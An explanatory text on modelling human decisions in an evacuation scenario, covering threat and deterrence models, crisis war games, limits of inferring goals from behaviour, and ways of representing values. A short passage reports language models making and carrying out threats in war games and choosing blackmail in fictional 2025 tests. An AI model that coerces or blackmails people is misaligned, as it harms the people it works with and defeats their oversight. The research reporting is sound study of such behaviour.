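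A forecast can also be right on average but wrong about the people who most need help. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, had language models fill in missing answers in a survey of 946 Floridians about their preparations for Hurricane Milton. The average error of their preferred method was close to zero, but only because errors for different groups cancelled out. The predictions were systematically too low for people who met at least two of four criteria, which were having a low income, belonging to an ethnic minority, renting their home and having a disability. The survey covered preparation rather than evacuation, but a town could make a similar mistake if it correctly forecast how many people would leave late but not where they lived, and so sent buses to the wrong streets.

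### When someone makes a threat

Suppose a caller tells the clinic's director that he will cut its power unless she pays him. D is what the payment would cost her, H is the harm a power cut would do, and p is the probability she gives to his carrying out the threat if she refuses. The simplest rule is that she yields if

D < p·H

If the demand costs 30, the harm is 100 and she believes the probability is 0.5, the expected harm is 50, so the rule predicts that she will pay. But she may hate giving in to a bully. If k is the cost of giving in, which measures her *defiance*, she yields if

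D + k < p·H

When k is 25, paying costs her 55 in total, so the prediction flips and she refuses.

| Her belief, p | No defiance (k = 0) | Defiance (k = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Pays | Refuses |
| 0.75 | Pays | Pays |

Both rules assume that paying makes her safe. If she thinks there is a probability q that he will cut the power even if she pays, she compares the cost with (p − q)·H instead. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.25, paying reduces her expected harm by only 25, so she refuses even without defiance.

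The system has to estimate belief (p) and defiance (k) separately for each person. A director who doubts the caller (p = 0.25, k = 0) and a defiant one who takes him seriously (p = 0.5, k = 25) both refuse. If the police then tell both that the probability is 0.5, the first pays and the second still refuses. Averaging k across a group is also misleading. If half the group have k = 0 and half have k = 50, half will pay at p = 0.5, but a model that gives everyone the average k of 25 predicts that nobody will.

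The town can learn little about either number from how the director behaves when no one is threatening her. Before the call, she has no reason to form a belief about this caller, and k affects only those choices in which she could give in to someone. A defiant director and a compliant one might buy the same insurance and behave the same way in every drill. The town could tell them apart by comparing how each responds to a hazard and to a threat. Suppose each would pay 30 for a generator if there were a 0.5 chance of a storm causing the same power cut that the caller threatens. If one of them refuses to pay the caller 30 at the same odds, and paying him would prevent the cut, her k is at least 20. But the town can't observe how she responds to a threat until someone makes one.

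Experiments can partly fill the gap. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other can accept, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing. People often reject low offers. Someone who turns down 2 euros out of 10 gives up 2 to stop the other player from getting 8, which a purely selfish person wouldn't do. The responder knows exactly what rejection will cost, so the game measures something like defiance without involving belief. But it is a weak guide to extortion, because a person who rejects an offer of 2 euros may still pay a caller who endangers her patients.

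The political scientist Rose McDermott criticises this approach, arguing that coercive policies undermine their own goals because they rely on economic models "totally at odds with human psychology". An economist could reply that the rule already includes psychology through k. But unless someone measures k in advance, the economist can explain any refusal afterwards by assuming that k was large.

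The threat may also change k. Suppose the director has a k of 15 and would pay to avoid a harm of 100, because paying costs her 45 and the expected harm is 50. The caller then threatens a harm of 120, in terms so insulting that her k rises to 40. Paying would now cost her 70, more than the expected harm of 60, so she refuses even though the threatened harm is larger. A model that keeps k fixed would predict that she pays.

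### What people believe about punishment

A law with a penalty has the same form as a threat, so research on crime can test how belief and harm affect real decisions. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews studies of how beliefs about punishment affect whether people break rules. Perceived risk influences them more than actual risk does. The perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity.

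This conflicts with the yielding rule, which treats likelihood and severity alike. A 10% chance of a 1,000-euro fine and a 50% chance of a 200-euro fine both have an expected cost of 100 euros, but Tyler's review implies that the second will deter more people. He also cites an estimate that risks below about 30% have little or no effect, in which case the first fine would deter hardly anyone.

The perceived likelihood of punishment predicts individual behaviour poorly. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk accounted for only about 5% of the variation in drug use. People also revise their estimates of the risk with experience. In another study, a well-publicised crackdown reduced drunk driving at first, but offences returned to their earlier level as people realised that the police still caught few drivers.

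Tyler concludes that people's compliance depends more on whether they think an authority is entitled to give orders than on fear of punishment. He is one of the main researchers behind this view, but he reports that later studies have widely replicated it. He also warns that threats can undermine the trust that makes people cooperate. If the town threatens to fine drivers who turn back, the threat probably won't stop Ana and may make her less willing to believe that a bus is collecting her father. Explaining why the buses need the road and letting her say where her father is might work better. These findings don't apply directly to the caller, because nobody thinks he is entitled to the money.

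### Leaders and crisis games

When the target of a threat is a head of state, forecasters may have years of speeches and decisions to study and still disagree about how he thinks. *Decision Modeling as an Aid to Strategic Planning and Crisis Action* (Davis, 1997) describes two models of Saddam Hussein in July 1990, just before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The first, in which he was pragmatic and fairly cautious, rated conquering Kuwait as "very bad" for him. The second, in which he was more ambitious, more willing to take risks and contemptuous of American resolve, rated it "very good".

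Davis scores each option by a weighted average of its likely outcome L, its best outcome M and its worst outcome W:

N = (aL + bM + cW) / (a + b + c)

Outcomes range from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), and the weights a, b and c represent the leader's attitude to risk. In the second model, Saddam saw the likely and best outcomes of conquest as very good, and the worst as marginal (0). With weights of 2, 2 and 1, the score is 1.6, which rounds to "very good". A more cautious leader might see the worst outcome as very bad and use weights of 1, 1 and 3. His score would be −0.4, which rounds to "marginal".

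Like some of the research Tyler reviews, Davis's approach includes a threshold below which people treat a risk as zero. A warning that raises a leader's estimate of the risk from 2% to 10% may therefore have no effect on the leader's decision. Davis recommends keeping two or three models of an opponent instead of a single best guess. His team began its work after the invasion of Kuwait, so the second model wasn't tested by explaining it. He reports that the models did predict Saddam's later failure to withdraw, but one case can't show how often such models are right.

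Crisis war games, in which players act as governments, could provide more cases. Language models can play thousands of them, but the results are useful for forecasting what people will do only if the models choose as people would. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models agreed with humans less about Arctic sovereignty disputes than about the other crises it covered. A model that matches human players in one crisis may therefore fail to match them in another.

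*Artificial Intelligence Applications to Deterrence* describes an agent that plays a deterrence game against the same opponent many times and tries to infer the opponent's preferences from its moves. These preferences might be a dislike of unequal outcomes, of gains for the challenger or of losses for the defender. The agent learned such preferences in simulation, which shows that the method can work when an opponent has them. The paper proposes experiments with people to find out how they decide. Even if the method works on people, it needs repeated encounters, and the clinic's director may get only one call.

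### Threats and AI agents

AI agents can also receive and make threats, but their behaviour is not evidence of how the director would behave. In 3,604 games, Adl and Williams had eight language models play the governments and other parties in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised that the United States might use coercion. In the English-language games, prompts about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level.

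Adl and Williams also used the models' moves to estimate how much weight each model gave to material gain, returning favours and injuries, equality, norms and keeping commitments. Because changing the wording altered the models' behaviour so much, these estimates may reflect a model's response to a particular prompt more than any lasting preference.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have made threats in war games and carried them out, and have resorted to blackmail in hypothetical settings. In tests by Anthropic in 2025, AI agents chose blackmail based on a prediction of how a particular executive would respond to a threat. The scenario was fictional, so the tests show what the agents would try, but not whether a real executive would have given in.

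A system that can estimate the director's belief and defiance well enough to protect her also has the information needed to choose an effective threat against her. The town should therefore restrict which people and software can see these estimates, and delete them once the danger has passed.

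## Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Goal inference works out what a person wants from their behaviour by assuming how they make decisions. The usual assumption is noisy-rational choice, meaning that people tend to choose what serves their goals but sometimes make mistakes. If the assumption is wrong, a system can predict someone's behaviour correctly and still infer the wrong goals. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without any assumption about how a person decides, their behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function.

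### Three readings of one drive

In one argument, a person's decision procedure p turns her reward function R into a policy π, so π = p(R). An observer who already knows Ana's complete policy can predict what she will do in any situation, and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. The observer still cannot tell which p and R produced the policy, because any R is consistent with it when paired with a procedure that ignores R and outputs π.

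In the earlier example, Ana's reward function at the junction gave 0.8 to turning back and 0.2 to driving on. Her turn fits two other readings equally well:

| Reading | Reward for turning back | Reward for driving on | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.8 | 0.2 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Reversed | −0.8 | −0.2 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Turn back, whatever the rewards |

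On the sensible reading, Ana wants her father to be safe and acts accordingly. On the reversed reading, she wants him to come to harm and always picks the worst means to that end. On the indifferent reading, she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. An observer who extends each reading to the rest of her life will make the same predictions from all three, even about what she says. On the reversed reading, for example, she asks for a bus to collect him because that is the worst way to get what she wants. But to help her get what she wants, the system should send the bus if the first reading is right and keep her father in the clinic if the second is. If the third is right, it need not do either.

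Armstrong and Mindermann describe another reading of Ana's behaviour, in which she wants at every moment to do exactly what she does. A system that used this reading would never find a mistake to correct. If she braked on ice and skidded, for example, the system would infer that she had wanted to skid.

A system that knows nothing about R can't protect itself by choosing its own actions cleverly. *Regret* is the reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues:

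max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the system's policy. The left side is its regret under the least favourable reward function, and the right side is half the largest regret that any policy could have. Suppose the system can send the bus or not, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the system picks an action worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always sends the bus, some reward function gives it that regret. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, which is half the maximum. The theorem implies that only an assumption about Ana can rule out such a loss, not that the loss is likely.

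### Why simpler explanations don't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help us infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its p and R.

No reading can be much simpler than Ana's policy itself, because anyone who has p and R can get the policy just by applying p to R. The indifferent reading is close to this minimum, since it needs only the policy and a short instruction to ignore all rewards. The reversed reading is about as complex as the sensible one, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

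Suppose the shortest description of Ana's policy takes 10,000 characters. The indifferent reading might take 10,020. The sensible reading might take 12,000, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The reversed reading might take 12,010. A preference for short descriptions then favours the indifferent reading and barely distinguishes the other two.

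The claim that the sensible reading of a person's behaviour is longer than the indifferent one is an unproven conjecture. The main reason given for it is that a sensible reading contains a great deal of detail about bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's decision procedure would have to include such differences.

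The proof also assumes a "reasonable" computer language. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible reading. That reading would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had given it the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying p to R, reversing both signs, or turning a policy into a procedure that ignores rewards. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

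Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the reading in which Ana is indifferent is still close to the simplest. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude that reading, but would allow mixtures that treat Ana as indifferent in some situations and as wanting whatever she does in others.

### A complete table of behaviour

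Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. His "easy goal inference problem" is the task, described earlier, of working out what a person wants from a complete table of what she would do. The name is ironic, because he thinks the problem is far from solved even for a system with unlimited computing power.

Christiano's table doesn't show which entries are mistakes, and making it more accurate wouldn't help, because a perfectly accurate model of Ana would repeat her mistakes. Programs such as BEAST-GB, Centaur and Chiron, all published since 2025, are steps towards something like this table, but their developers trained them to match people's choices and answers, not to judge whether those were mistaken.

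Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question had no clear answer. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be reproductive success, which nobody wants a planning system to pursue.

He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. Inferring that Ana is heading for the clinic is one such task. But if the town used residents' behaviour to decide how to rebuild after the fire, it would have no simple model of their mistakes to rely on.

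### What a correct model leaves open

Suppose the town assumes noisy-rational choice and is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state exactly what a person's policy then leaves undetermined. Two changes to a reward function have no effect on her behaviour. The first, *potential shaping*, moves reward earlier or later:

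R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward. Neither change affects how policies are ranked, so the inferred reward function ranks them all as Ana's real one does.

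A system that infers what people want from their choices learns less from someone who never makes a mistake. Perfect choices reveal a person's best policy but not how she ranks the others. If a person sometimes takes a worse option, how often she takes it indicates how much worse she finds it. Observing people in several settings can also narrow down their rewards, according to research summarised by Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

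### Small errors in the model

Some mistakes in the assumed procedure are harmless. If the system knows Ana's full policy but has the wrong value of b, it scales its estimate of her rewards up or down without changing how they rank policies. A wrong b does more harm when the system has seen only a turn or two, as in the earlier example.

A wrong discount factor can do real damage. Suppose leaving town directly is worth 1 to Ana. A detour to the clinic has two steps, so its value is the reward for reaching the clinic plus γ times the reward for leaving town with her father. Her real γ is 0.9, but the system assumes 0.8:

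| Rewards | Reaching the clinic | Leaving with her father | Value of detour at γ = 0.8 | Value of detour at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's real rewards | −2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Inference A | −1.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Inference B | 9.6 | −10 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The detour's true value to her is 1.6, so at b = 1 she takes it about 65% of the time. With the assumed γ of 0.8, A and B both also value the detour at 1.6, so they fit her behaviour equally well. A is nearly right, but according to B she loves arriving at the clinic and hates getting her father out. If the town later corrects γ to 0.9 and keeps the inferred rewards, a system using B will advise her to drive on without him.

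Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure is possible however small the error in γ. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Two reward functions chosen at random are almost always about 0.5 apart. If γ is even slightly wrong, no inference method based on the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

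The system can also misjudge what Ana wants if it is wrong about the results she expects from her actions. Suppose she thinks the river road is equally likely to be clear or to have a queue. Rewards of 4 for a clear road and 0 for a queue then fit her behaviour as well as 0 for a clear road and 4 for a queue, because both average 2. If the system wrongly assumes that she thinks a clear road is 90% likely, the first pair makes the road worth 3.6 and the second makes it worth 0.4.

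The standard models can also infer the wrong preference when the estimate of Ana's policy is slightly off. If she takes the hill road on 51% of trips, a sample in which she takes it on 49% will reverse her inferred preference. This matters little if she hardly cares which road she takes. But Skalse and Abate prove that requiring larger rewards doesn't remove the problem, because most of a large reward function may have no effect on behaviour, and the small remainder then determines the ranking.

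All these theorems concern the worst case, where a model fails if there is even one bad pair of reward functions. The smaller the error in γ, the more extreme the rewards must be for inference B to give the wrong advice. The town could exclude any reward function in which Ana hates rescuing her father, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restrictions of this sort may avoid some of the failures. But the town would have to base the restriction on something other than her behaviour, and it helps only if it still allows her real reward function.

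### Options she didn't have

A system can also be wrong about what Ana could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

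Suppose a fallen tree has blocked the hill road, and the system doesn't know. Ana can take the river road, which has two minutes beside the fire, or a farm track of the same length, which has four. She takes the river road. The system gives equal prior probabilities to two hypotheses, that she avoids the fire (with the penalty of 2 per minute from the earlier example) and that she doesn't care about it. Its conclusion depends on which routes it thinks she chose between:

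| Routes the system considers | Probability that she avoids the fire |
|---|---|
| River road and farm track (her real options) | 0.66 |
| Hill road and river road | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.20 |

If the system lists the correct routes, her choice is evidence that she avoids the fire. If it includes the closed hill road and leaves out the track, the same choice becomes strong evidence that she does not avoid the fire.

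Freedman and colleagues tested five types of error in simulated grids, where a robot had to learn how a person felt about lava and long routes. The median loss was zero for every type, because the error was usually too small to change the robot's best route. But the average loss was high for the type in the example, where the robot's list includes a best option that the person doesn't have and omits some of her real options. That average was 2.06, about the value of reaching the goal, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's options and some extra ones. A few very large losses accounted for much of the higher average. In the worst cases, the person had picked the best route open to her, but it was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes through lava.

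The researchers therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short. In Ana's case this would raise the probability only from 0.12 to 0.20, so it is no substitute for finding out that the road is blocked. The experiment used 24 trials of each type, mostly with random lists, so it can't show how often such errors occur with real people.

### Assumptions that people share

People manage to interpret each other every day. Nobody who saw Ana turn back would think she wanted to harm her father. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone can't supply them. If the town tells the system that people usually want their relatives to be safe and usually choose fairly sensible means, it becomes very improbable that Ana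 wanted to harm her father or didn't care what happened to him.

These assumptions are less reliable when people disagree about what is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Ana goes back into danger for her father, one official may see devotion and another panic. A system will fit her behaviour equally well whichever judgement it adopts.

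A language model could supply shared assumptions about why people act as they do, since people often explain each other's behaviour in writing. But it may rely too much on which goals are plausible in general, as GPT-4o seemed to in tests by Gusmão and colleagues, and too little on what the person being observed does.

Examining a person's internal reasoning might also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour to judge his hand. The observer would need to know what each part of the program represents, which is much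 harder to establish for a human brain.

### Learning biases from data

Instead of assuming a particular bias, a system could try to learn people's decision procedure. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid in which some squares were worth visiting and others were worth avoiding. Some were short-sighted, for example, and others were overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers used it to infer their rewards. They then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect chooser would earn by following the inferred rewards:

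| How the network modelled people's decisions | Share of possible reward, average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning therefore worked better than making the wrong assumption. But both learning methods needed an extra assumption or extra data to get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result. One assumed that people were close to perfect, and the other had 7,000 examples in which the researchers already knew what the person wanted. Both also assumed that a person has the same biases in every task.

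The results for simulated people who made no mistakes show what happens without that help:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting from perfect choice | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact calculation, without a neural network | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted people's actions best recovered almost nothing of what they wanted, while the exact calculation recovered nearly everything despite predicting worst. Its low accuracy is partly an artefact, because several actions were often equally good, but the table still supports Christiano's point that a developer can't choose between models of human error by predictive accuracy alone.

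Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's imprecision lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it. They point to the result for people who chose perfectly, where replacing the exact calculation with a network that had learned from known rewards reduced the score from 98% to 87%. But when the same people chose with some randomness, the exact calculation scored only 9% and the learned method scored 91%. Averaged over all 12 kinds of people, the learned method scored 89.5% and the exact calculation 71.9%. None of these results involved real people, but they give a town that can't be sure how its residents decide more reason to use the learned method than the paper's conclusion suggests.

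### More realistic models of bias

Researchers can also build known human biases into the model. Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology. The study confirmed that the wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and found that reducing the mismatch reduced the errors. This is encouraging because the worst-case theorems leave open whether a better model helps in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a small remaining mismatch will do little harm.

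The system also has to attribute the right bias to the person. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. If the system accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, it can infer that he wanted to finish on time. If it instead models him as overvaluing immediate rewards, it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete his draft so that he can write it again.

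### Asking the person

Asking Ana could settle many of these questions. It is quick and can reveal goals that nobody had put on the list, as it did in the experiments by Sikes and Sreedharan.

In theory, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies when a system asks a person what she wants, because answering is also behaviour. Christiano's table of what she would do in every situation already includes every reply she would give. To learn from her answers, the system has to assume that she usually means what she says and knows what she wants. Those assumptions are reasonable, but people's statements about their own values can change with trivial things such as the order of the questions.

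A person's answers may also rest on false beliefs about the system. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine someone who asks a household robot for tea. She expects good tea, but the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. Asking her whether tea is all she wants won't help, because she didn't realise she needed to specify the quality of the leaves.

Suppose she also gives the robot a plan to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but the plan is still informative. The robot works out that she expects the result to be a cup of good tea and a ladder beside the cupboard. Her goal must be some part of that result, so the robot can ask which parts matter and then find its own way to achieve them. This requires the robot to know her beliefs about the robot, and it assumes that her plan would give her what she wants if those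 beliefs were true.

Ana might similarly ask the system to keep the lights green so that she can drive her father out of town, because she doesn't know that it can send a bus. She expects a result in which her father is out of town, in her car and with her. The system should ask whether he has to travel with her or could take a bus and meet her at the shelter, rather than whether she is sure that she wants green lights.

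## Ways to represent human values in a planning system

Ana can tell the planning system that she wants her father out of the clinic, but that isn't enough to decide who should board the evacuation buses first. Two 20-seat buses will load one after the other at the clinic, where 40 patients and 50 residents without cars are waiting. Many of the residents have small children. The system is comparing three boarding rules. Under "patients first", nobody else boards while a patient is waiting. Under "families first", small children and their parents board first. Under "queue order", people board in order of arrival, which would currently give patients 12 of the 20 seats on each bus.

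To choose a rule, the system needs a stored representation of what matters to people. The seven kinds below store different information, so they fail in different ways.

### A single reward function

The most common representation is a single reward function. Developers can infer it from people's behaviour or learn it from comparisons. For comparisons, people say which of two outcomes is better, and a program finds the rewards that make their answers most probable, assuming noisy-rational choice.

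Suppose Ana compares many pairs of boarding plans. She picks patients first over families first 73% of the time, and families first over queue order 73% of the time. With b = 1, rewards of 2 for patients first, 1 for families first and 0 for queue order fit these answers. These rewards imply that she'll pick patients first over queue order 88% of the time, which the town can check. The system then forecasts each rule's outcomes and picks the rule with the highest expected reward.

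Ana may put patients first because they can't walk out, but the rewards don't record that reason. If ambulances arrive for half of them, the reason no longer applies to those 20 people, but the reward for seating them stays the same unless the comparisons happened to mention ambulances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A system that stores only the preferences doesn't keep those reasons and values.

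Scoring each option with a single number also means that any two options are either equal or one is better. Ana may be unable to rank a patient against a small child. If she thought their claims were equal, a slight advantage, such as the patient boarding a minute faster, would make her choose the patient. If it doesn't, she doesn't consider their claims equal, and no pair of numbers describes her view. One alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list is to store a range of scores. If patients score 1 to 3 and children 1.5 to 2.5, the ranges overlap, and the system can refer the choice to an official.

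Defenders of reward functions can cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that if someone can rank every pair of options and her rankings meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function represents them exactly. They can add that someone has to decide who gets the seats anyway, and that a ranking written down in advance is easier to challenge than a driver's guess. These are good reasons to compute a ranking, but they don't justify treating every part of it as equally well founded.

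### Values tied to checkable properties

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten universal values, such as benevolence, which people rank differently. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, build a formal model consistent with his theory but don't adopt his list, because they think values should come from the people concerned. They report that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia held quite different values.

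Their *value taxonomy* is a diagram with an abstract value such as fairness at the top and more specific versions of it below. At the bottom are properties that a program can check. Each item has an importance, for example from −1 to 1, and the importance of a general value is an average of those directly beneath it. To score a plan, the system multiplies each property's importance by how far the plan satisfies it, then averages:

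alignment = Σ importance(p) × satisfaction(p) / number of properties

Suppose the town divides fairness into helping those in need and respecting the queue. It measures the first by the share of seats that go to patients, and the second by how closely boarding follows the order of arrival:

| Property | Importance | Patients first | Queue order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats go to patients | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
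| Boarding follows arrival | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Alignment | – | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Patients first wins narrowly. But an engineer might add another property that nearly duplicates the second, such as how few people get overtaken, and give it the same importance and scores. Patients first would then fall to 0.43 and queue order would win with 0.51, even though nobody's values had changed. Noisy-rational choice has a similar fault when a programmer lists one option twice. Averaging within each branch before combining the branches would prevent the reversal here.

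A property can also fail to capture the value it is meant to represent. Osman and d'Inverno's main example is an app called uHelp, whose users ask each other for favours. A group of single parents understood fairness as not asking for more help than one offers. But the paper's formula for this property divides the number of requests by the number of offers and requires the result to be *greater* than 1. As printed, it gives the best scores to people who ask for much more than they offer.

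The best argument for taxonomies is that a careful reader can find errors like this slip, which would be much harder to see inside a learned reward function. People can also argue about the properties one at a time. When uHelp's designers considered a group that helps older people, balanced give and take no longer seemed fair, because the older members mostly needed help and weren't expected to volunteer. The designers therefore redefined fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers.

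### Scoring the rule instead of the plan

The town could also choose a boarding rule before any fire and publish it. It would then need a score for how well a rule serves a value across all the situations that might follow. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* reports that researchers often use such scores without defining them mathematically, and names one exception, the method of Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) in *Value alignment*.

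They treat a value as a preference between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 for how much better state s′ is than state s with respect to that value. A norm, meaning a rule about behaviour, changes which states follow from an action. Its alignment is the average change in preference per step, over all the paths the world could take under the norm:

alignment = Σ over paths Σ over steps Prf(s, s′) / total number of steps

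For the buses, take the value of protecting people who can't leave without help, and let Prf be the increase in the share of patients who are across the bridge. Patients are slow to board. Under patients first, the second bus might therefore reach the bridge too late, while under queue order both buses always get across:

| Rule | Path | First bus | Second bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients first | Both buses cross | +0.5 | +0.5 |
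| Patients first | Only the first crosses | +0.5 | 0 |
| Queue order | Both buses cross | +0.3 | +0.3 |

"Patients first" scores 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, and "queue order" scores 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. But the formula counts every path equally. If the second bus has a 90% chance of being too late under "patients first", its probability-weighted average is only 0.275. "Queue order" is then better even for the patients, since it saves 24 of them, compared with an expected 22 under "patients first".

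Sierra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting the paths when their probabilities are known. This works well for a planning system, which already forecasts those probabilities. The system also has to forecast how people will respond to the rule. For example, if residents learn that patients board first, some may claim to be patients.

The paper's test leaves such responses out. Two simulated players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate in a game for points, under no tax, a flat tax of one third, or a graduated tax that took a larger share of larger gains. Their choices were random or fixed in advance, so a tax changed what they kept but not how they played. The test sampled 20,000 runs of ten rounds and used four definitions of "equality". Under the strictest definition, the graduated tax was best aligned whenever one player always made the same move and the other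 varied. Under two weaker definitions, the taxes usually made no difference. Under the fourth, which assumed a player cared only about his own gain, having no tax was best aligned in some cases. The town would have the same difficulty with "protecting people who can't leave", because the score depends on how somebody turns those words into a formula.

### Personal weights over shared values

Residents may agree on what each value means but disagree about how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, represent this by giving everyone the same scores for each value and each person their own weights:

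score for a person = w₁ × value₁ + w₂ × value₂ + …

Suppose the town keeps the two scores from the taxonomy. Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on helping those in need and 0.2 on the queue, while a neighbour's weights are 0.4 and 0.6:

| Rule | Need | Queue | Ana | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients first | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Queue order | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Anyone whose weight on need is above 0.6 will favour patients first. The system can therefore show the two neighbours exactly what they disagree about, which it couldn't do if it stored one reward for each rule.

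The method first learns the shared scores from comparisons in which people say how much better one course of action serves a given value than another. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn each person's weights from their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated firefighters who had to balance "professionalism", which meant following good practice, against "proximity", which meant putting saving lives ahead of almost everything else. The method recovered their weights almost perfectly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8. Rankings based on the learned values were also correct for more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences.

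In a second test, simulated drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced their choices exactly but sometimes got the weights wrong:

| Weights | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, which makes the two values hard to separate. The town could have the same problem if the patients were always at the front of the queue in drills. Boarding patients first would then fill the buses in the same way as boarding in queue order, and no one could tell from records of the drills which principle a resident cared about.

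Wrong weights can still rank most plans correctly while the values stay correlated, and defenders can reply that the system needs only the right ranking. With the wrong weights above, the program ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly. But the correlation could break in a fire, where patients may arrive last, and the wrong weights would then pick the wrong rule.

The results are also a best case, because the simulated agents followed weighted sums, as the method assumes, and the program learned weights from each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its choices. The researchers say they have tested a similar framework on real data, though only for single decisions. They also note that some societies may not agree on what a value means, in which case there are no shared scores to weight.

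### Standards for a role

Learning people's weights more accurately wouldn't settle whether the system should act on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to what they call the *preferentist* approach, which treats preferences as an adequate account of human values and satisfying them as the goal of an AI system. They raise several objections besides the loss of reasons and the problem of options that people can't rank.

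The usual standard of rationality, maximising expected utility, doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A mayor who wants his own voters to board first can still meet this standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

A person does not have a single fixed set of preferences to satisfy. At a town meeting, Ana may say that the sickest should board first in an evacuation. During a fire, she may want her father to board first, although others are sicker. A system meant to match her preferences has no obvious way to choose between the two. Adding up many people's preferences creates further problems, because the total may not reflect what is good for them or what they could accept.

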